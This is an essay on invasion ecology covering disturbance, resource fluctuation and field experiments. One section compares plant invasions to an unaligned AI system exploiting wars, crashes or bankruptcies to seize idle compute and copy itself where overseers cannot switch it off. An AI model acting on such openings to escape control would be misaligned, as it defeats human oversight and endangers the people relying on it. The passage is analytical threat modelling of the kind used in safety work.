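# Disturbance and fluctuating resources as openings for invaders, in ecology and in the AI transition

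## Invaders, residents and the question about AI

Invasion ecology is the study of how species establish and spread in places where they did not live before. Many of these species travel with people. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, the Oxford zoologist Charles Elton (1958) described how the Colorado beetle, an American potato pest, escaped control at Bordeaux in 1920 and had occupied almost all of France by 1935. Most newcomers fail, and one old explanation of why some succeed is disturbance. A fire, a plough or a herd of cattle damages the plants already in place, and newcomers live on the resources those plants no longer use.

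A similar question about artificial intelligence is whether a war, a crash or some other upheaval would let an AI system with the wrong goals establish itself among systems with the right ones. Ecologists have tested their version of the question in the field for decades, while answers to the AI version rest on arguments, simple models and a short record of incidents.

### A meadow before and after a fire

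In an old meadow with no bare ground, the grasses and herbs that live together and compete with one another form a community, and each established species is a resident. The residents' leaves shade the soil, and their roots take up most of the water and nitrogen. Light, water and nutrients are resources, meaning that plants need them and that whatever one plant takes is unavailable to its neighbours. A thistle seed that blows in may well germinate, but the seedling will be in deep shade with dry soil around its roots, and it will probably die.

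Now a fire passes through the meadow. A disturbance here is any event that kills or damages residents, including grazing by cattle and burrowing by gophers. A thistle seed that arrives a month after the fire is no different from the earlier one, but it lands in full light, the dead roots beside it draw no water, and the ash has returned some of the nutrients that the burned plants held. If the thistle grows, sets seed and spreads through the meadow, it is an invader. Meanwhile the surviving grasses resprout and eventually cover the ground again. Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000), in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*, turned this picture into a general theory, in which a newcomer's chances depend on the supply of a resource minus what the residents take up.

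The pasture study *Invasibility of a Nutrient-Poor Pasture through Resident and Non-Resident Herbs Is Controlled by Litter, Gap Size and Propagule Pressure* cites work from temperate and tropical grasslands and forests in which more seedlings emerged and survived in gaps than in intact vegetation. Seedlings often did better in large gaps than in small ones. But *Spatio-Temporal Variation in Contrasting Effects of Resident Vegetation on Establishment, Growth and Reproduction of Dry Grassland Plants* reports that colonisation of abandoned fields went better when an opening coincided with suitable weather or soil, and that plants did not always use an opening that soon closed.

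Many ecologists use "invader" only for non-native species, which people have brought in from another region. Davis and colleagues also applied it to native shrubs and trees that encroach on old fields, and they cited a detailed 1995 comparison in which exotic invaders and native colonisers were functionally indistinguishable. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) agree. They accept the distinction between native and non-native species as valid for management and policy, but they call it value-laden and would prefer scientists to classify invasions by process. The broader sense also suits a comparison with AI, because a dangerous new system could easily come from the same companies, and run on the same chips, as the systems it competes with.

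### Numbers, traits and openness

Suppose someone counts ten thistles in a burned meadow and one in a neighboring unburned meadow. Fire may be the reason, but the burned meadow may also lie along a road and receive ten times as many seeds, or its thistles may belong to a hardier species. To separate such explanations, Davis and colleagues adopted a distinction that the ecologist Mark Lonsdale had made a year earlier. Whether an invasion happens depends on how many newcomers arrive, what they are like, and how open the place is. Ecologists call the number and frequency of arrivals propagule pressure (a propagule is a seed or anything else that can start a new population). They call openness invasibility, meaning how easily newcomers establish themselves for a given number and kind of arrivals.

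That last condition is what makes invasibility measurable. Davis and colleagues proposed the chance that a single arriving propagule establishes and survives, or else the ground that invaders cover after a set period under a known propagule pressure. The relation between numbers and openness then takes a line of algebra. If each seed has a probability p of establishing, and N seeds arrive and succeed or fail independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability E that at least one succeeds is therefore

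E = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In an invented example, p, the chance that a seed becomes a thistle, is one in a thousand in the closed meadow and one in a hundred after the fire. With 100 seeds, the chance of at least one thistle is about 10% before the fire and 63% after it. But 1,000 seeds falling on the closed meadow also give 63%. An observer who sees only the thistles cannot tell whether the meadow became more open or more seeds fell, so a fair test of disturbance has to hold the number of seeds constant. These figures also assume that each seed survives or dies independently, which overstates the chances because seeds that land in the same dry week tend to die together.

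Elton's book describes real cases in which one of these factors stands out. In the 1860s Leopold Trouvelot, a French astronomer at Harvard, kept eggs of the European gipsy moth at his house in Massachusetts. A few eggs or caterpillars got out, and that tiny propagule pressure was enough to start one of the major caterpillar plagues of New England.

For the white dead-nettle, a nettle-like herb without stings, the place seems to matter most. In the Caucasus it lives in woodland among a rich mixture of other species. In Britain, where it has probably grown for hundreds of years, it fills roadsides, field edges and waste ground but has never entered the native woods. A lack of time or seed is an unlikely explanation, as is an inability to live in woodland. Elton admitted that nobody knew what kept it out.

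### From Elton's farmland to windows in time

Elton wrote for lay readers, expanding three talks he gave on BBC radio in 1957. In records of pests and weeds, he noticed that invaders turned up mostly on land that people had cultivated or heavily altered, and that only a minority got into woods and natural waters. He called whatever stopped the rest "ecological resistance", and conceded that the phrase "largely describes ignorance and not knowledge".

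He attributed invasions more to the simplicity of the habitat than to spare light or nitrogen. Farmers plant foreign crops without their full set of accompanying animals, grow them in pure stands, and kill most other living things there, so a newcomer meets few enemies or competitors. He also listed exceptions, such as the American grey squirrel, which did well in rich woodland and had replaced the red squirrel across much of the English Midlands.

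The farmland pattern is weaker evidence for disturbance than it looks, because farms also receive far more foreign organisms than woods do. The vine aphid *Phylloxera*, for example, spread through Europe on vine-stocks that growers moved. Tropical forest raises the same difficulty. Elton took the apparent lack of insect outbreaks there as a sign that rich communities are stable, but he dropped the claim once more data had come in. Daniel Simberloff and Anthony Ricciardi, who annotated the 2020 edition of Elton's book, add that several later authors have noticed how few foreign species invade tropical forests. Those authors generally attribute this to low propagule pressure and the large extent of still undisturbed forest, rather than to diversity. Simberloff and Ricciardi write that disturbance favours invasion in many circumstances, often by freeing light or nutrients, but that invasions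 often happen in undisturbed habitats as well.

Textbooks now call Elton's observation the disturbance hypothesis. In *A conceptual map of invasion biology*, Enders, Havemann and colleagues (2020) state it as the claim that non-native species succeed more in highly disturbed ecosystems than in relatively undisturbed ones. It is one of 39 hypotheses on their list, which has a separate entry for Elton's other idea, that diverse communities resist invaders. So even if the evidence for the hypothesis is good, disturbance would explain only part of why species invade.

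Elton thought mainly about how open different kinds of place are to invaders, but he recorded one case of openness changing over time. Some weeds now common in British cornfields and along roadsides were widespread soon after the last Ice Age, when the country was open tundra and plants competed less. They dwindled as meadow and forest covered the land, then spread again on the open ground of farms.

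Later plant ecologists shortened the timescale from millennia to seasons. Gabler and Siemann (2013) trace this change in *Timing of Favorable Conditions, Competition and Fertility Interact to Govern Recruitment*. John Harper had used the term "safe site" for a spot free of the hazards that kill a seedling, such as soil that is too wet or too dry. In a 1986 paper on what he called plant invasion windows, Johnstone considered how such sites are scattered through time. An invasion window is the limited period during which a newcomer can establish.

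According to Davis and colleagues, Johnstone explained invasion in very general terms, as the removal of a barrier that had kept a species out. Enders and colleagues now define his idea more narrowly, through "empty niches", which are roughly the ways of living in a community that no resident has taken up. The availability of these niches varies over space and time. "Barrier" is the more useful word here because it can cover thick turf, a dry spring or a flock of sheep. When the sheep leave, a seedling may survive even though no extra water or nitrogen has appeared.

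In 1993 Myster reviewed how trees invade abandoned farm fields. He stressed "windows of opportunity" that open in a wet year, for instance, and close in a drought year. Rain alone can open such a window, so an opening does not require a disturbance such as fire or ploughing. Surveying each field only once can therefore mislead, because a field that is open to invasion one year may be closed the next.

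### The question about AI

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. By this definition, an aligned system can still do harm, for example by faithfully helping its owner commit fraud.

Suppose that aligned systems come first. They and the people who run them have most of the compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) and most of the money to buy more. They also have most of the staff and software that detect hostile programs and shut them down. An unaligned system that appears only after they have these resources is late, whatever the date. A system that already controls part of the compute, and that everyone wrongly took for aligned, is instead a resident with a hidden fault, which is a different problem.

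In calm times, the latecomer would face something like the closed meadow. Paying customers use most of the chips, account owners check their accounts, and security teams hunt for unauthorised programs. Would a turbulent phase, such as a war, a financial crash or a mass cyberattack, let the latecomer gain a foothold it could not otherwise gain? A foothold here means enough compute to keep running and to copy itself, in places where the people in charge cannot switch it off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that such systems would be most likely to gain ground during crises.

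The question compares turbulent times with calm ones, so the answer can be no for two different reasons. Defences might hold through the upheaval, or they might be so poor that the system would have got in without it.

As with the thistles by the road, anyone who saw unaligned AI systems spread during a war could easily misidentify the cause. The war might increase the number of unaligned systems, if rival governments hurry their training and skip the tests. It might change what the systems are like, if armies order ones that are good at deception and at breaking into networks. It might also leave compute idle or pull security staff onto other work, and only this last effect is a change in invasibility.

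Damage frees resources for a newcomer only if it removes the resident and leaves the resources intact. Fire kills the grass and leaves the soil, whereas a missile that destroys a data centre removes both the resident and the resource. A bankruptcy looks more like the fire, because the chips stay in their racks and nobody may be watching them closely until a creditor finds another tenant. If the ecological theory applies to AI at all, a bankruptcy gives a newcomer a better opening than a missile strike does.

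Security capacity fits the meadow comparison less well, because an invader does not need it the way a seedling needs water. It works as a barrier in Johnstone's sense. The closest parallel in Elton's book is the human effort against invaders, which he divided into quarantine at the border, eradication of the first small colonies, and control, which keeps numbers down. British trappers eradicated the muskrat, which had escaped from fur farms, within a few years, while there were never more than a few thousand at one time. If a war had called the trappers away partway through, the muskrat might have become permanent without any change in the rivers.

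Plant ecology suggests checking, in an upheaval, whether compute or money falls idle, how long its owners take to reclaim it, and whether an unaligned system is present in the meantime. It cannot settle whether such a system would succeed. Davis and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how far their theory applied to animals, since aggression and dominance might make an animal invader less dependent on unused resources. An AI system that can steal passwords is more like such an animal than like a plant, and it might even cause the upheaval itself. The residents differ from plants too, because people who run aligned systems can foresee a crisis and lock down their idle machines beforehand.

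## The theory that unused resources make a community invasible

Davis and colleagues proposed that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever the amount of unused resources rises, whatever the cause. Ecologists now call this the fluctuating resource hypothesis. They treated a fire and a wet spring as the same kind of event because both can leave resources unused. In a very wet spring, every grass in a meadow may survive, but more water enters the soil than the grasses take up, and a thistle seedling can live on the rest.

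The theory needs one assumption, that competition weakens as more of a resource lies unused. Davis had defended this two years earlier in work on tree seedlings growing among herbs. If it holds, more of any limiting resource (one whose shortage is holding growth back) should make invasion easier, while more of other resources should not. For example, extra nitrogen does not help a seedling that is dying from lack of light.

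### Supply minus uptake

Davis and colleagues call the unused amount resource availability:

availability = supply − uptake

They drew this as a graph with supply on the horizontal axis and uptake on the vertical axis. Both axes have the same units, so a diagonal line marks the communities whose residents take up everything that arrives. A community close to the line has few unused resources. It moves away from the line and becomes more invasible if supply rises (a shift to the right), uptake falls (a shift down), or both.

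Some invented figures, in units of nitrogen per week, show the possible moves. A resource pulse is a temporary rise in supply.

| Event | Supply | Uptake | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Resource pulse, such as fertiliser washing in from a field | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Damage, such as heavy grazing | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Pulse and damage together | 14 | 5 | 9 |

The pulse and the damage each leave 5 units unused, so on this theory a newcomer has the same chance after either. Disturbance matters only through the resources it frees. Suppose a fire cuts uptake to 5.5 units, but the bare soil then erodes and supply drops to 6. Only half a unit is left over, so the theory implies that the burned ground is harder to invade than before the fire. If Elton's observation about disturbed land were a rule, the ground would be easier to invade. The theory also predicts that a community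 is easiest to invade after a pulse and damage together, as happened in experimental plots at Buxton in Derbyshire.

A pulse of resources helps invaders only if supply rises faster than the resident plants increase their uptake. If the grasses raised their uptake from 9 to 13 within a few days, they would take up the added fertiliser and the unused amount would stay at 1. This may partly explain why fertilising does not always help invaders. *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species* cites a meta-analysis in which exotic plants made better use of added nitrogen than native plants did, but also studies suggesting that added nutrients can suppress exotic plants.

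Totals for a whole meadow can also be misleading, because a gopher mound may have plenty of unused light and water while the turf around it has almost none. Davis and colleagues point out that frequent small disturbances of this kind can let invaders in without any change across the community.

### Drought in both directions

Drought can make a community harder to invade if the resident plants survive it. Suppose that a dry summer cuts the water supply from 10 units to 7, and that the grasses all survive and take up 6.8. That leaves 0.2 units unused, compared with 1 in an ordinary summer, so seedlings do worse.

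A harsher drought cuts the supply to 4 and kills half the grass. Few seedlings are likely to establish during the drought, but when rain brings the supply back to 10, the surviving grass takes up only 5 units and leaves 5 unused. The milder drought closed the meadow to invaders, but this one opens it after the rain returns.

Davis and colleagues cite firmer evidence for the effect of mild drought than for that of severe drought. In experiments from 1998 and 1999, Davis and other co-workers imposed drought on herbaceous vegetation and found that it became less invasible while the drought lasted. Of severe drought, Davis and colleagues wrote only that it "may increase invasibility" once it has made gaps. They also noted that some short-lived plants often spread for a while after drought has weakened the perennials around them, which is consistent with that claim.

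They suspected, plausibly, that this reversal had confused earlier attempts at a general theory. A survey that lumps mild and severe droughts together might show no average effect on invasion even if each kind has a strong effect, and one that ends when the rain returns would miss the opening for invaders.

### Seven predictions

Davis and colleagues drew seven predictions from the theory:

1. Places where resource supply swings widely, through enrichment from outside or release by the residents, are more invasible than places with a steady supply.
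2. A place is more invasible just after supply has abruptly risen or uptake has abruptly fallen.
3. Disturbances, diseases and pest outbreaks raise invasibility if they add resources or reduce the residents' capture of them.
4. Invasibility rises when residents take a long time to capture the extra resources.
5. Bringing grazing animals into a community makes it more invasible, especially where nutrients are plentiful.
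6. A community's diversity has no necessary relationship with its invasibility.
7. Its average productivity, meaning roughly how much plant matter it grows, has no general relationship with its invasibility either.

The prediction about slow recapture concerns how long the surplus lasts. In the example where the pulse leaves 5 units unused, suppose that a seedling needs at least 3 to survive. If the residents increase their uptake by one unit a week, the surplus falls to 3 after two weeks. If they increase it by only half a unit a week, this takes four weeks. The surplus then stays large enough for seedlings for twice as long, and about twice as many seeds may land in that time. Two communities that look equally damaged the day after a fire can therefore admit quite different numbers of newcomers. Ecologists have since measured how long such openings last.

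In this theory, productivity does not determine how invasible a community is, because resource supply and uptake can both be high or both be low. Plants on rich soil compete intensely, which probably keeps newcomers out most of the time, but a disturbance can interrupt that competition. In a harsh place, the conditions kill newcomers until a mild spell lets some survive. Average conditions are therefore a poor guide to when either place can be invaded.

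Schoolmaster and Snyder (2007), in *Invasibility in a spatiotemporally fluctuating environment*, disputed this prediction. They cite evidence that trees die and are replaced faster in more productive forests. In their mathematical model, this rate of replacement, called turnover, strongly affects invasibility. Productivity might therefore matter, though whether it helped or hindered invaders would depend on how fast conditions fluctuated.

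All seven predictions concern how open a place is, but an open place won't be invaded if no seeds arrive. Davis and colleagues therefore expected invasions to come in episodes, when an opening coincides with a supply of seeds. They also doubted that any single theory would explain every difference in invasibility. Later work supports this doubt, at least as a description of the field. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* counts 23 hypotheses about what makes ecosystems invasible. It groups six of them around access to resources, but still lists disturbance, increased resource availability and opportunity windows separately.

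### Full communities and leftover resources

Davis and colleagues denied that a community's invasibility is necessarily linked to its diversity, which went against an older line of theory. Around 1970 the ecologist Robert MacArthur modelled competing species as points along a resource axis, as if lining up seed-eating birds by the size of seed they eat. The more species on the axis, the more fully they use it, and the harder it is to fit in another. On this view a newcomer has to use resources differently from the residents. This is an equilibrium theory, because it assumes that the residents' numbers have settled and that together they use nearly all the resources.

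Levine and D'Antonio (1999), in *Elton revisited*, reviewed the mathematical models that related diversity to invasibility and found that in all of them, more diverse communities were harder to invade.

Davis and colleagues answered that the number of species in a community does not determine how much of a resource they leave unused. A stand of a single grass that takes up 9 of 10 units is as hard to invade as a meadow of forty species that takes up the same amount. Either can become very easy to invade if supply and uptake fluctuate enough. *Mechanisms of invasions* (2007), a modelling paper written with seaweeds in mind, similarly concluded that communities resist newcomers by using as much of the resource as possible over the long term and keeping its availability steady, and that species richness does not in itself protect them.

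The field evidence that Levine and D'Antonio collected also fails to match the equilibrium models. In surveys, and in experiments that added invaders to natural communities, diverse communities tended to be more invaded. Levine and D'Antonio attributed this mostly to other factors that vary with diversity, such as resources and disturbance. Davis and colleagues suggested, more specifically, that diverse plant communities often grow on poor soils and so respond more strongly to nutrient pollution.

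Diversity and fluctuation are also hard to separate in a laboratory study of microbes, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*. The more diverse communities were more invasible, but 8 of the 17 communities fluctuated persistently in size and composition, and these were about twice as diverse as the stable ones. Invaders succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts on the fluctuating communities. Fluctuation may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of diversity. However, it came from interactions among the microbes, not from pulses of food, so the study supports Davis and colleagues only loosely.

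The claim that there is "no necessary relationship" is also hard to refute with evidence. Studies would give mixed results if diversity had no effect, but also if diversity kept invaders out and richer soil or more frequent disturbance hid the effect. Experiments that build communities with chosen numbers of species are a better test, but those that Levine and D'Antonio reviewed also gave mixed results.

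The equilibrium models begin with a community that has already settled down, a state that Levine and D'Antonio say natural communities rarely reach. Most of them also count an invasion as successful only if the newcomer is still there at the new equilibrium. The ecologist Michael Crawley had objected in 1987 that knowing what lets an invader persist does not explain how it got in. Davis and colleagues explained that a newcomer can get in by using resources that are temporarily spare, such as extra water in a given month, even if it lives exactly as the residents do.

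Perhaps the residents never filled all the niches. In *Competing species leave many potential niches unfilled*, Ashby, Watkins and colleagues note that classical theory predicts no vacant niches, but observations suggest many. In their model, species pack the available niches densely when one resource can substitute for another, as seeds of different sizes can. The researchers attribute the vacancies to resources that can't substitute for each other. These vacancies differ from the opening after a fire. An unfilled niche stays available for years to the right kind of newcomer, whereas surplus water is available to almost any plant for a few weeks.

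David Tilman's stochastic niche theory of 2004 lies between these positions. In this theory, residents draw resources down to low levels, and a new arrival must survive a daily risk of death while it grows to maturity on what they leave. With fewer resources, it grows more slowly and spends more days at risk. Suppose a seedling needs 100 days to mature and has a 10% chance of surviving them. If scarcer resources stretch this to 200 days, the chance falls to 10% of 10%, or 1%. A modest change in what the residents leave can therefore make a large difference to invasion, which is a more precise claim than Davis and colleagues made.

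Tilman expected diverse communities to leave fewer resources unused, which would make them harder to invade. He and Davis agree that invaders depend on unused resources, but disagree about whether the amount available depends mainly on which species are present or on what has recently happened to them.

### Getting in and staying in

A thistle that establishes after a fire may be gone ten years later, once the grass has grown back. Davis and colleagues suggested that the resource fluctuations that let a newcomer in may also allow it to persist, because competition never stays intense long enough to eliminate it. But persistence can't be assumed, since they also described the spread of short-lived plants after droughts as temporary.

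Coexistence theory, which the ecologist Peter Chesson did much to develop, gives a way to check. It asks whether a species increases when it is rare and its competitors are common. MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine (2009), in *Plant invasions and the niche*, applied it to invaders with a short formula:

r = s × (fitness difference + niche difference)

Here r is the newcomer's growth rate per individual when it is rare, and s only converts the units. The fitness difference is the newcomer's average advantage or disadvantage against the residents, for example in drawing down a nutrient that both need, and it applies whether the newcomer is rare or common. The niche difference always favors whichever species is rare. A deep-rooted plant among shallow-rooted ones has the deep water to itself, but loses that benefit as its own species becomes common.

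With s equal to 1 and an invented niche difference of 0.3, there are four possible outcomes. The residents' column is based on how the residents would grow if they were rare and the newcomer common.

| Newcomer's fitness difference | Newcomer's growth when rare | Residents' growth when rare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.8 | Residents repel it |
| −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | It persists, at a disadvantage |
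| +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | It dominates, and residents persist |
| +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 | It displaces the residents |

MacDougall and colleagues infer that most established introduced species belong in the two middle rows, because most stay at low density and do little harm. Differing from the residents helps a newcomer establish, but it also helps the residents survive alongside it. A newcomer needs a large fitness advantage to displace them.

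A single pulse raises the newcomer's growth for only a season, and then the old differences apply again. Persistence depends on growth averaged over good and bad years. Because r is a logarithmic rate, yearly values can be added. If the newcomer in the top row, which shrinks at 0.2 a year in closed turf, grows at 1.5 in the year after a fire, its numbers multiply by about 4.5 that year. With a fire every five years, it gains 1.5 and loses 0.8 over each cycle, so it persists. With a fire every ten years, it gains 1.5 and loses 1.8, so it eventually disappears. A survey in the year after a fire would record a successful invasion in both cases.

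The fire may kill newcomers too. Schreiber (2025), in *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems*, developed the mathematics for populations that grow continuously and suffer sudden losses at intervals. One simulation removes about 63% of every species after each growing season, which lowers each population by 1.0 on the logarithmic scale. If each fire did that to the invented newcomer, its gain per fire would drop from 1.5 to 0.5, and even a fire every five years would no longer save it. Schreiber also shows, in a model fitted to five grassland species in Ireland, that disturbance can drive a species extinct by cutting back a neighbour that helps it grow. Damage on its own does not rescue a weak competitor. *The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions* (1997) argues that harshness alone does not make competition unimportant and that coexistence still requires niche differences.

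Suppose a population doubles in good years and falls to 40% of its size in bad ones. Over one good and one bad year, its yearly growth factor averages 1.2, but the population multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks. In *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution*, Dean and Shnerb (2020) argue that a species invading a varying environment therefore needs a positive logarithmic growth rate when rare, as well as positive average growth. They add that only the sign of the logarithmic rate is a reliable guide, because in some cases a species with a higher rate has a lower chance of invading.

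Fluctuations can nonetheless help a newcomer persist, which Dean and Shnerb explain with a model of a forest. At each step a fraction of the trees dies, and two species fill the gaps in proportion to their seeds. Suppose that half the trees die, and that a rare newcomer produces twice as many seeds per tree as the resident in good steps and half as many in bad ones. Its numbers multiply by 0.5 + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5 in a good step and by 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 in a bad one. Over one step of each kind they multiply by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, a gain of 12.5%, even though neither species is better overall. The newcomer gains because surviving adults limit its losses in bad steps. If every tree died at each step, its numbers would multiply by 2 × 0.5 = 1, with no gain.

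The two tree species in that example do well at different times. Schoolmaster and Snyder considered the harder case, in which both species get good conditions at the same places and times. In their model, the newcomer narrowly failed in a constant environment. They then let the chance that a seedling establishes rise and fall. Half of the newcomer's population was replaced each year. When the resident's turnover was faster, at 90%, rapid fluctuations helped the newcomer and slow ones slightly hurt it. When the resident's turnover was slower, at 10%, the pattern reversed.

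Plants with fast turnover soon crowd into whichever spots have recently been good. If conditions change quickly, those spots have turned bad by the time the plants fill them, and the new good spots are free. If conditions change slowly, the plants hold the good spots for years. Fluctuation can therefore concentrate competition where a newcomer would do best, contrary to the prediction that places with pronounced fluctuations are more invasible. The model varies establishment rather than resource supply, so it does not refute Davis and colleagues on what happens right after a resource pulse, but it undercuts the inference that invaders who benefit from the pulse will have lasting success.

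Other models support that step more. In *Biodiversity is enhanced by sequential resource utilization and environmental fluctuations*, species use up several resources one after another, and a varying supply changes which resource runs out first. Under this varying supply, most random sets of species ended up with more surviving species than resources, which was rare under a constant supply. A newcomer could persist in such a community if it does well when the resources run out in a particular order and that order keeps recurring.

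An invader can also grow at first but change the numbers of other species in a way that drives it extinct. Levine and D'Antonio describe these outcomes, which the ecologist Ted Case called indirect failures. They were fairly uncommon in Case's models and became more frequent as diversity rose. The resident species may still suffer badly before the invader dies out.

Conditions do not always return to what they were after a disturbance. In *Community ecology theory as a framework for biological invasions* (2002), Shea and Chesson introduced the term "niche opportunity" for the conditions that favour an invader, including resources, natural enemies and the physical environment. They expected disruption to increase such opportunities most where it leaves the residents poorly adapted to the new conditions. For example, a thistle that would have been crowded out as the old turf recovered may persist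 if the soil stays rich in nitrogen and the old grasses no longer grow as well.

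## Field experiments that add nutrients or water, or remove plants

Fertiliser and irrigation increase the supply of resources, while digging up or mowing resident plants reduces how much they take up. Experimenters can test whether unused resources govern invasion by applying these treatments separately and together, and sowing the same newcomers in every plot. Davis and colleagues expected each treatment to help newcomers and the combination to help them most.

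### Equal sowing at Buxton

J. Philip Grime, one of the three ecologists who proposed the theory, had already run such an experiment on poor limestone grassland near Buxton. In 18 plots set up in 1990, he and M. J. W. Burke crossed a gradient of fertiliser with a gradient of disturbance, so that each plot contained many combinations of the two. They renewed the treatments every year. The disturbances included gaps of different sizes and mowing to different heights at different seasons. They sowed a single seed mixture of 54 species, none of which had grown at the site before (Burke and Grime 1996, *An Experimental Study of Plant Community Invasibility*).

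Every patch at Buxton received the same seeds in the same numbers, so, unlike with the thistles by the road, a difference between patches reflects how open they were. The sown species were previously absent, so any plant of those species almost certainly grew from the sowing.

The number of invaders that established depended strongly on how much bare ground the treatments had created. Invaders did best where Burke and Grime had both created bare ground and added fertiliser. Damage to the dominant plants, particularly the grass sheep's fescue, was an important part of the effect. By 1995, fertiliser and disturbance had each increased the cover of the sown species, and the two together had increased it most.

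The 1996 paper analysed the first phase of the invasion, when seedlings were establishing, and found the same combination to be the most favourable. Cover alone would not have shown whether more invaders had established, because fertiliser might only have made the same number grow larger.

Large-seeded species established fairly evenly across all conditions, while small-seeded ones depended more on disturbance. A large seed probably carries enough food to keep a seedling alive through some weeks of shade. A patch of turf that is fairly open to a large-seeded species can therefore be almost closed to a small-seeded one.

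The Buxton experiment illustrates the theory well but is not quite an independent test of it, because Davis, Grime and Thompson already had the early results when they proposed it. The yearly treatments also kept the fertilised ground rich in nutrients and the disturbed ground open, so the experiment shows the effects of repeated enrichment and damage more than those of a single pulse.

### Nitrogen, bare ground and poor soils

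Hobbs and Atkins (1988) ran a similar test in the wheatbelt of Western Australia. Davis and colleagues report that disturbance combined with added nutrients also made the vegetation there more invasible. On nutrient-poor ground, added nutrients increased the diversity of both native and introduced species, and Hobbs and Atkins concluded that a shortage of nutrients was limiting both groups. This supports the claim that the same process admits new species whatever their origin. Hobbs (1991), in *Disturbance of a precursor to weed invasion in native vegetation*, later identified the same two conditions for invasion after disturbance that appear in the theory, a freed resource and a supply of seeds.

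Californian grassland on serpentine rock has such poor soil that a little nitrogen makes a large difference. Huenneke and co-workers reported in 1990 that adding nitrogen helped several alien grasses invade. An earlier paper, *Effects of fertiliser addition and subsequent gopher disturbance* (1988), suggests how. Researchers spread slow-release fertiliser on half-square-metre plots in this kind of grassland, and grasses almost entirely replaced the native forbs (broad-leaved herbs) that usually dominate there. Each year's dead grass formed a heavy mulch. Soft brome, a European grass, could establish through it, but far fewer forbs could.

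The fertiliser therefore made the plots easier for one kind of newcomer to invade and harder for another. This is compatible with the theory if light became the limiting resource under the mulch. But whether a fertilised plot has become more invasible depends on which plants are arriving.

Surveys of natural variation in nitrogen are harder to interpret than experiments. Davis and colleagues cited Harrison (1999), who attributed the low invasibility of serpentine grasslands to their lack of nutrients. Lu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Different Growth Responses of an Invasive Weed and a Native Crop*, cite Harrison against the theory, because the number of invasive species in a grazed Californian grassland was unrelated to soil nitrogen. Both readings could be right, since serpentine soil may be too poor for most invaders even if small differences in nitrogen from place to place have no visible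 effect.

Digging lets in light, clears space and releases nitrogen from dead roots. In a thesis on Australian native grassland, Wijesuriya separated some of these effects. Seventy days after digging, the soil held 20 times as much extractable nitrogen as undug soil, and about twice as much phosphorus. Weeds grew more on the dug plots, more still with added nutrients, and less with added sugar. Sugar feeds soil microbes, which take up nitrogen as they multiply, so adding it removes nutrients while leaving the ground bare. Nutrients must therefore account for at least part of the weeds' success.

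A laboratory experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* separated the effects of added resources and open habitat more cleanly. According to *Disentangling the mechanisms underpinning disturbance-mediated invasion*, adding resources raised the success of two different types of invader, whereas opening habitat had little effect, with or without the extra resources. The result favours the theory of fluctuating resources over the older idea that disturbance helps newcomers simply by making room. It applies only partly to plants, because clearing them also lets in light, which is itself a resource.

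*Grassland species response to soil disturbance* describes another field experiment, in which nutrients again mattered more than soil disturbance. Eighteen months after treatment, annual plants, most of them exotic, made up more of the cover where the soil had received nutrients, but disturbance made no difference to them. A count at eighteen months could have missed an early flush of annuals on the disturbed soil. Heavy disturbance also reduced the total number of species from about 21 per square metre to about 15.

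### A few weeks of water

Water suits this kind of test because an experimenter can add or withhold it within hours. In a 1999 study of trees invading old fields, Davis and other co-workers independently varied the supply of water and its uptake by competing plants. Davis and colleagues describe invasion as depending critically on how much water was available, whether supply or uptake had changed. This is the most direct test of the theory's central idea that the available resource is supply minus uptake. In a follow-up experiment in 2001, Davis and Pelsor found that changes in availability lasting no more than a few weeks affected how well newcomers did.

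*Invasibility of grassland and heath communities exposed to extreme weather events* (Kreyling, Beierkuhnlein and colleagues, 2008) describes a German experiment that simulated drought and heavy rain on the scale of a local once-in-a-century event. The researchers planted grassland and heath communities in 90 plots, each two metres by two. In early summer, some plots spent 32 days under rain shelters and others received 170 mm of water over 14 days. The researchers counted, identified and removed plants that arrived on their own from the surrounding meadows, roadsides and woods, rather than sowing invaders themselves. They recorded 6,543 of these plants in 2006 alone.

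Drought reduced the number of invaders by about a third, and heavy rain nearly doubled it. The plots did not differ in spring, before the treatments. They differed significantly just afterwards and most of all in autumn, so two weeks of extra water still affected the number of invaders months later. Natural seed arrival is less controlled than sowing every plot equally, but uneven seed arrival is unlikely to explain the result because the plots differed only after the treatments.

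The resident plants' cover and biomass hardly changed, although soil moisture changed a great deal. So the rain helped invaders by raising the water supply, not by damaging residents. The drought, though rare, was mild in the sense that matters to the theory, because it left the resident vegetation standing. The experiment therefore confirms that such a drought makes a community harder to invade, but it does not test whether a drought severe enough to kill residents makes one easier to invade.

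Kreyling and colleagues had also expected diverse communities to take up water more reliably and so dampen the effect of the weather. But drought and rain each had about the same effect regardless of diversity. Two-species communities did have more invaders than four-species ones, so diversity and fluctuation both mattered in this experiment, independently of each other. This fits neither the view that diversity determines invasibility nor a strong reading of the view that diversity is irrelevant.

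### Digging in Montana and La Pampa

Dean Pearson of the US Forest Service, Ortega and colleagues (2018) ran an equal-sowing experiment on two continents, described in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*. They chose nine grassland sites in western Montana and ten in La Pampa, Argentina. Native perennial bunchgrasses dominate both regions, and cattle graze both.

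At each site the researchers marked out three blocks, each with four plots one metre square. In each block they dug up and removed the plants from one plot, sowed exotic species into another, did both in a third and left the fourth alone. They sowed 19 species in Montana and 20 in La Pampa, using fewer seeds of the large-seeded species because such plants produce fewer in nature. A year later they counted the seedlings and subtracted the number in matching unsown plots, which averaged 0.8 per plot. They repeated the procedure on new plots the next year.

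Digging let more of the sown plants establish in both regions. Overall, more than three times as many established in the Montana plots as in the La Pampa plots, and the dug Montana plots had by far the most. The seed mixtures differed between regions, but an analysis of the six species in both mixtures gave the same pattern, so hardier species in the Montana mixture are unlikely to explain the difference.

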